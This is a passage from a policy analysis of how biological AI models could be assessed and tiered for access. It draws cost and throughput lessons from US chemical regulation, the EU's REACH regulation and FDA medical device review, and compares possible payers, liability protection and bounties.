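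An experiment could come much closer. Funders could recruit developers of new models that specialists agree belong at level 1, such as interaction scorers, and pair models of similar type and likely popularity. For two years, one model in each pair, chosen by coin toss, would be open to everyone, and the other would require a level 2 check. The model-sharing site Hugging Face can already require users to register and accept a licence. A smaller set of pairs could test the phone calls and identity checks of level 3.

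The researchers would then look for each loss separately:

- For delay, they would record the time from a user's request to approval, and from a model's release to the first paper by an outside group.
- For concentration, they would compare the institutions and countries of the people who use each model in a paper or fine-tune it.
- For work moving abroad, they would check whether a larger share of those papers and fine-tunes comes from outside the country that imposed the check.
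- For projects never begun, they would need people who never applied. They could ask a random sample of computational biologists which models they plan to use, then go back a year later and ask what they dropped and why.

Download counts would be misleading, because automated programs inflate the figures for open models but can't get past a registration page. Papers and fine-tunes take longer to appear but are a fairer measure. Use varies greatly between models, so the experiment would have to be fairly large. If paired models typically differ in use by a factor of two or three even when both are open, about 160 pairs would give a good chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in use. That is 320 models, or roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's catalogue.

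Google DeepMind could provide initial evidence more easily. It has presumably kept records of who applied for the AlphaFold 3 weights, how long each decision took and whom it refused. Breaking these down by country and type of institution would show whether the virologist's problem is common among applicants.

The experiment would probably underestimate how much a blanket rule would slow research. A user who dislikes the registration page could switch to the open model in the pair, or a similar one, and lose very little. If every unassessed model started out restricted, there would be fewer open models to switch to. Researchers could partly correct for this by putting all new models of one type behind the check and leaving another type open, but with only a handful of types to compare, the result would be much less certain.

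## Who pays for the assessment, and whether it gets done

An assessment method helps only if somebody pays to use it, and the starting tier largely determines who has a reason to pay. If unassessed models start in a restrictive tier, a developer who wants to publish one must arrange the assessment that moves it down a tier. If they start in a permissive tier, the developer can publish first, and a public body or volunteer then has to pick the model out of a thousand others, pay for the assessment and find the danger.

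Governments have used both arrangements for chemicals and medical devices for decades. Their records show how many were tested, how long testing took and what it cost.

### Chemicals that were already on the US market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allows the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and the Act let them stay there. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2006) is Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It reports that EPA had by then required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000, and had banned or limited only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

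The Act made it hard for EPA to order testing. EPA first had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and exposure might be substantial. For a chemical made in small amounts, EPA therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require testing. Writing one test rule took 2 to 10 years and could cost EPA hundreds of thousands of dollars.

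The programme was slow from the beginning. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals, and it hadn't finished assessing those. EPA tried harder after 2009, but by 2013 it had ordered tests on only 34 more, according to GAO's later review, *Chemical Regulation*. Companies then needed at least two more years to carry out the tests.

EPA covered many times more chemicals by asking companies to volunteer than by legal order. In 1998 it invited companies to provide basic safety data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts over a million pounds a year. Companies agreed to cover most of them, although more than 200 still had no sponsor in 2006. But a university group with a three-year-old protein model has less money, and less of a reputation to protect, than a company that sells a million pounds of a chemical.

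For new chemicals, the Act required a company to notify EPA 90 days before making one and hand over any test data it had. It didn't require the company to produce any data, and few did. EPA estimated the toxicity of most new chemicals by comparing them with known chemicals of similar structure. The method was rough, and a company's production forecast could change substantially after the review. Even so, Stephenson reported that these reviews led to action on more than 3,600 new chemicals. A simple review before release produced far more protection than a strong power to investigate afterwards, which EPA hardly ever managed to use.

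### The 2016 reform moved the bottleneck to the reviewers

Before Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, EPA screened notices of new chemicals and concentrated on the worrying ones. Now a company may make a new chemical only after EPA has decided whether it poses an unreasonable risk, so EPA has to act on every notice.

EPA couldn't keep up with its workload, which has grown about fivefold while staffing hasn't kept pace, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA’s Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022, which EPA blamed mainly on a shortage of staff. EPA later drafted a plan to improve the programme, but GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* found that the plan didn't identify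 the resources it would need. In July 2025 EPA announced that it had cut its total workforce by nearly 23%.

Chemicals already on the market are still allowed by default, but EPA must now work through them in order of priority. EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*, updated in October 2026, lists 38 chemicals. In ten years, EPA has finished evaluating 22 of them and issued final rules restricting five. EPA counts 42,578 chemicals as active in US commerce, so evaluating all of them at this rate would take about 19,000 years. Nobody plans to do that, because most chemicals don't need such a thorough evaluation, but EPA must still decide which ones do.

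The reform also allowed EPA to charge industry fees, which should cover 25% of the cost of this work. Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) shows that the receipts fell short. In 2024 EPA estimated the cost at $146.8 million a year. It had expected to collect about $20 million a year in fees, but from 2019 to 2024 it collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million a year, except in 2021, when it started a new batch of evaluations and collected $28.6 million. The fees depend on events such as a new notice or a new evaluation, but EPA has to pay its staff every month.

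According to EPA's *TSCA Fees Table*, a notice for a new chemical currently costs $37,000, or $6,480 for a small business. The manufacturers of an existing chemical share a fee of $4.287 million when EPA evaluates it. EPA acknowledges that higher fees are generally associated with fewer new chemicals, and some of the chemicals that companies don't introduce might have replaced more toxic ones. EPA's authority to charge these fees is also insecure, because Congress postponed a longer renewal and extended it only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

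### "No data, no market" in Europe

GAO has contrasted the US law with the European Union's, which generally requires companies to provide the health data. The EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) took effect in 2007 and follows the principle "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, with more data required for larger amounts. The rule also covers chemicals that companies had sold for decades, but it gave them until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to comply, depending mainly on the amount.

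REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, produced files quickly. By the first deadline, companies had submitted 24,675 files on 4,300 substances, according to the European Commission (2013). By the last deadline, in 2018, they had registered more than 20,000 substances. The US, by comparison, issued fewer than 200 test orders in its first 27 years of reviewing chemicals.

Many of the files were poor. Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* reports that the agency evaluated 286 files in 2018 and asked for more information on 211, or 74%. Assent sells help with compliance, and the share for all files may be lower because the agency often picks files that look suspicious. But public bodies reached a similar judgement. BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, a study from Germany's environment ministry, screened 1,932 files on chemicals made in the largest amounts and concluded that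 the data needed to improve. In the entries that needed further analysis, companies had mostly supplied data on a different substance or given a reason for leaving the data out. The European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard* also lists gaps in the files as a problem to fix.

A company that wants only to sell its product will probably spend as little as it can on the file, because submitting a complete file gets the product onto the market, usually before anyone has checked the contents. The law originally required the agency to check 5% of the files. In response to the problem, the agency planned to check about 30% of registered substances by 2027.

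Even a poor file is better than none, because it identifies a responsible company and gives the regulator something to question. The Commission judged in 2013 that the data available for managing risks had significantly improved. EEB's *Position paper on the REACH review 2018* (2019), from a federation of environmental groups, quotes the Commission's estimate that REACH could bring benefits of at least €50 billion for health by 2030 and €50 billion for the environment by 2025. These figures are forecasts, and a campaign group chose the quotations. The Commission found that the main direct costs to companies came from registering chemicals and passing safety information along the supply chain.

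REACH's 2015 fee schedule cut the registration fee by 35% for medium-sized firms, 65% for small ones and 95% for the smallest. ECHA, the chemicals agency, checks the size of firms that claim a discount. Companies registering the same substance must also share data, so a small firm can pay for access to existing tests instead of repeating them. National helpdesks answered thousands of questions, most from small and medium-sized firms.

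In a survey for a study published by the European Commission, two thirds of firms reported no effect on their international competitiveness, and larger firms reported effects more often than smaller ones. The survey could not reach firms that had stopped selling a chemical and closed, but it is still some evidence that a duty to produce data need not ruin small firms if they can share the cost.

### New medical devices start in the highest class

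US medical device law comes closest to a restrictive starting tier. Since 1976 it has sorted devices into three classes, from class I (simple ones such as bandages) to class III (such as pacemakers), which needs the strictest approval. A new device goes into class III automatically, however harmless it looks, unless it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

In 1997 Congress created De Novo review, a quicker way to move a device to a lower class. The maker submits evidence that ordinary controls would keep the device reasonably safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then place it in class I or II. At first a maker had to apply for clearance of the device as equivalent to an existing one, and be turned down, before requesting De Novo review. Congress removed that step in 2012. FDA has granted several hundred requests since 1997.

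One of these requests concerned an AI system. In 2018 FDA cleared IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, and would have had much less reason to do so if it could have sold the software without review. That evidence opened a cheaper route for other makers, and two years later a rival program, EyeArt, reached the market by showing that it was equivalent to IDx-DR.

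FDA handles roughly 3,000 equivalence applications a year but only a few dozen De Novo requests, and most class I devices need no application at all. The restrictive default is workable partly because so few devices face it, but it also gives makers a reason to describe a new product as similar to an old one.

FDA's fees change every October. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a De Novo request cost $173,782. Firms with sales of up to $100 million paid a quarter of that, $43,446. FDA charges nothing for devices meant only for children, or for applications from government bodies that won't sell the device commercially. It aims to decide 70% of De Novo requests within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant, but the whole process commonly takes most of a year.

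| Rule | Starting position | Who does the work | How many | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, existing chemicals, 1976 law | On the market | EPA must order each test | Fewer than 200 of 62,000 by 2006 | Up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for EPA to write one rule |
| US, existing chemicals, since 2016 | On the market | EPA evaluates | 22 finished by October 2026 | $4.287 million per evaluation, shared by manufacturers |
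| US, new chemicals, since 2016 | Off the market until EPA decides | Company sends what it has, EPA decides | Every notice, but mostly late | $37,000, or $6,480 for small firms |
| REACH | Off the market until registered | Company supplies data, agency checks a sample | Over 20,000 substances by 2018 | Company pays for data and a fee |
| US, new types of medical device | Highest class | Company tests, FDA decides | Several hundred moved down since 1997 | $173,782, or $43,446 for small firms, plus studies |

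Starting products in a restrictive tier got companies to submit something in every case, but what they submitted depended on the requirements for leaving that tier. Where filing documents was enough, regulators received thousands of files of uneven quality. Where an official had to make a decision, officials reviewed the evidence properly but became a bottleneck. The FDA avoids the worst of the bottleneck by exempting simple devices and letting later products rely on earlier decisions. A scheme for biological models could do the same by assessing a few good examples of a type, such as programs that only score whether two proteins interact, and then clearing the whole type.

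### What assessing a biological model might cost

Evaluators have published almost no prices for assessing biological AI models, so the costs in the table are estimates. They assume that a specialist costs $1,000 a day, or $250,000 a year, including overheads. The table covers the types of evidence in the earlier section on assessment.

| Kind of assessment | Work assumed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
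| Paper review | 2 to 5 days | $2,000 to $5,000 |
| Computer benchmarks | 10 to 30 days, plus computing | $10,000 to $30,000 |
| Expert testing | Two people for 4 to 8 weeks | $40,000 to $80,000 |
| Trial with people | 100 participants for 40 hours at $50 an hour, plus 200 staff days | $400,000 |
| Laboratory validation | 285 virus-sized DNA designs, plus 250 staff days | $400,000 |

The last row uses the size of the bacteriophage experiment. Each genome had about 5,400 DNA letters, so 285 genomes total about 1.5 million. At 10 cents a letter, a typical commercial price, the DNA alone would cost about $150,000. A test on human pathogens would cost much more because it would need a high-containment laboratory.

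The cheaper assessments look affordable next to the fees in other regimes. Benchmark tests on a biological model would cost less than EPA's fee for reading one chemical notice, and expert testing would cost less than half of FDA's De Novo fee. The expensive assessments make sense for only a few models. If restricting a harmless model costs $100,000 a year, an invented figure, then a trial with people costs as much as four years of restriction, and many models are obsolete by then.

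Developers may not pay even the smaller sums. A restrictive default tier gives them a reason to, but in academia that reason is often too weak. A company that sells access to a model keeps part of its value, whereas a university group that releases one openly gets citations and perhaps a better grant application, and most of the benefit goes to other people's research. If open release is worth $100,000 a year to all users but only $10,000 to the group that built the model, the group won't spend $20,000 on benchmarks over a one-year horizon, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost.

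### Working through the queue

The Global Risk Index found 1,131 tools. A team that assesses 100 models a year would need 11.3 years to assess them all, if nobody released another model.

Epoch AI's catalogue contains 1,196 models from about a year and a half, or roughly 800 a year, and developers will release many more. If 800 models arrive each year and one team assesses 100, the queue grows by 700 a year. After five years it would hold about 4,600 models, and a developer joining it then would wait 46 years. At $20,000 a model, the team would cost $2 million a year. Keeping up with new releases would take eight such teams. Clearing the backlog within three years as well would take about twelve, at $24 million a year, which is a quarter of the $96.4 million that EPA allocated to its chemical risk programme in 2025.

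Sorting the models first makes the job much smaller. Suppose a paper review costing $3,500 per model sends one model in ten on to the team. Reviewing new models would cost $2.8 million a year. The team would receive 80 new models a year and a backlog of 113, so it could keep up and clear the backlog in under six years. If the reviewers sent on 15% of models instead, 120 would arrive each year and the team would never catch up. Reviewers who feel unsure, or who worry about being blamed for a mistake, tend to send on more models, so a small increase in caution could make the scheme fail.

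If the team started with the index's 57 finalists, it would finish them in about seven months. The full shortlist of 367 would take less than four years. The observatory RAND is building should make it easier to choose which models to assess first, but its public website will carry only summaries, and RAND plans to reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government audiences.

The harm from an assessment backlog depends on the default tier. If unassessed models start in a restrictive tier, developers of harmless models lose users while they wait, and they complain to their funders and to politicians. That pressure may lead to more reviewers, as when device makers' frustration with slow reviews helped bring in the FDA's user fees in 2002, or it may lead to a weaker standard. If unassessed models start in a permissive tier, developers don't have to wait, but a dangerous model that is 900th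 in line stays public for nine years, and no one complains because no one knows it is dangerous.

The lack of a standing system can also lead to hurried decisions. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes what happened when Anthropic released Fable, a general-purpose model, in 2026. Officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions. SecureBio argues that a similar scramble over biology would be far more dangerous, because biological abilities are harder to measure than hacking skills.

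### Five possible payers

| Payer | Reason to pay for a good assessment | Effect on small academic groups | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong only if the model starts restricted and open release is worth a lot to the developer | Poor unless there is a large discount | Weak if the developer picks the assessor |
| Research funder | Moderate, since a dangerous model would embarrass it | Good for grant holders, nothing for others | Fairly good |
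| Government institute | It is the institute's job, while the budget lasts | Good if the service is free | Good, apart from political pressure |
| Hosting platform | Weak, because it wants more models | Good if the service is free | Moderate at best |
| Industry levy | None, so the law has to compel payment | Good if universities are exempt | Good if a public body spends the money |

Developers know their models best and decide whether to release them, which is a reason to make them pay for assessment. But a discount for small groups, which both chemical laws and the device law offer, would apply to nearly all of these developers. If 800 models a year each needed a $20,000 assessment, and 90% came from university groups with a 90% discount, fees would raise about $3 million of the $16 million needed. Letting developers hire their own assessors also creates a conflict of interest, because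 an assessor who often fails models will lose customers. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting the fees and assigning the assessors itself.

Research funders are in a better position because they already decide which models university groups can afford to build, and they can make assessment a condition of a grant and pay for it. A $20,000 benchmark test would add 4% to a $500,000 grant. That money would come out of research, though, so a funder would probably want to limit the full process to models that raise some concern. Companies and groups that built a model without a grant would need another arrangement.

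Carter and Butchello want funders to support free or cheap computing for hosted models, new managed access platforms and shared resources. The shared resources include public risk-rating rubrics vetted by biosecurity experts, model licences for each risk level, and tools for checking whether a user is legitimate. A shared rubric is a good investment because it saves each developer who uses it some of the cost of an assessment. But the proposals would mostly fund access controls and developers' own judgements. None of them would pay an outsider to assess a particular model, so a scheme that needs independent evidence would have to add funding for that.

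A government institute can assess models without charging anyone, and its staff may know things about weapons programmes that a university reviewer doesn't. If unassessed models start in a permissive tier, the institute is also the natural payer, since nobody else has much reason to assess them. The main warning is EPA's chemical programme, which had a legal duty, deadlines and a fee system but still fell behind and then lost staff. A free service would also attract developers who want official approval for models that no one was worried about, so the institute would need to be able to turn them down.

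Hosting platforms have the advantage of seeing a model when its developer uploads it. A platform could require a short declaration of training data and purpose before publishing the model, at almost no cost. Paying for assessments would be harder. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that even a platform that only provides managed access would be expensive to set up and maintain. A commercial platform that held models back would also lose developers to one that didn't.

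A platform run by a research community has less of this problem. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to setting up a platform with broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project suggested that journals support platforms for the models they publish. A journal could then ask for an assessment instead of open weights, which would help groups that can't publish because they withheld a model.

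An industry levy would put the cost on those who can afford it, such as drug companies that use open models and AI companies whose agents can run them. But it is hard to decide who counts as the industry when universities build most of the models. A levy would also need legislation, and Congress's short extension of the US chemical fees shows that the power to collect one can be insecure. Charging each company a fixed yearly fee would make the income steadier, because it wouldn't depend on how many models appeared that year.

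The best arrangement for university models is probably for funders to pay and a public body to choose the assessor. Companies could pay their own fees into the same pool. A government institute would have to cover models from countries that don't take part. This arrangement doesn't require unassessed models to start in a restrictive tier. But if they start in a permissive one, funders would have to act without pressure from developers, and the chemical programme suggests that public bodies rarely make much progress without it.

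### Legal protection and bounties

SecureBio proposes giving developers reasons to seek assessment without restricting them first. It wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any general-purpose model it buys or deploys, and to offer liability protection to developers who submit their models for testing and fix the risks testers find. This protection would appeal to AI companies because they could face lawsuits if their models contributed to an attack. SecureBio also wants these models' advanced biological abilities kept from unverified users by default.

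Under voluntary testing, companies often define the scope of the tests themselves, and nothing requires them to act on the results. The proposal addresses this weakness, but if a light test were enough to earn immunity, a company could get it easily and then have less reason to be careful. SecureBio evaluates models, so it may gain work from the policy. A 2026 Virginia law takes a first step towards a similar system by ordering a study of independent bodies that would check models against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval.

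Liability protection would do less for specialised biological models. A university group that gives away a protein model has little money and may never have considered being sued. The university's lawyers might care more about protection, and they could insist on an assessment before release. Protection might suit a company such as EvolutionaryScale better, because it has customers and assets.

Under a permissive start, somebody could also pay outsiders only when they find a problem. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) ranks safety bug bounties among seven kinds of measure that deserve priority. Software companies have long paid bounties to people who report security flaws.

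Suppose that a funder offers $50,000 for good evidence that a public model is dangerous. If 13 of the 1,131 tools are dangerous, someone who picks one at random can expect to earn at most about $575, less than a specialist's pay for one day. Picking from the 57 finalists raises the expected reward to as much as $11,400, or about 11 days' pay. Bounties would therefore draw people to models that already look suspicious, and the rest would go unassessed. That is a sensible use of scarce experts, and the funder would pay at most $650,000 if all 13 were found.

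Bounties have two drawbacks in biology. Collecting the evidence could be dangerous, so the funder would have to vet the hunters and forbid laboratory work on real pathogens. Hunters would also need to know which models look suspicious, and the Global Risk Index's list is private. The funder could share the list in confidence with vetted hunters, but access to the list would then be restricted while the models on it stayed open to everyone.
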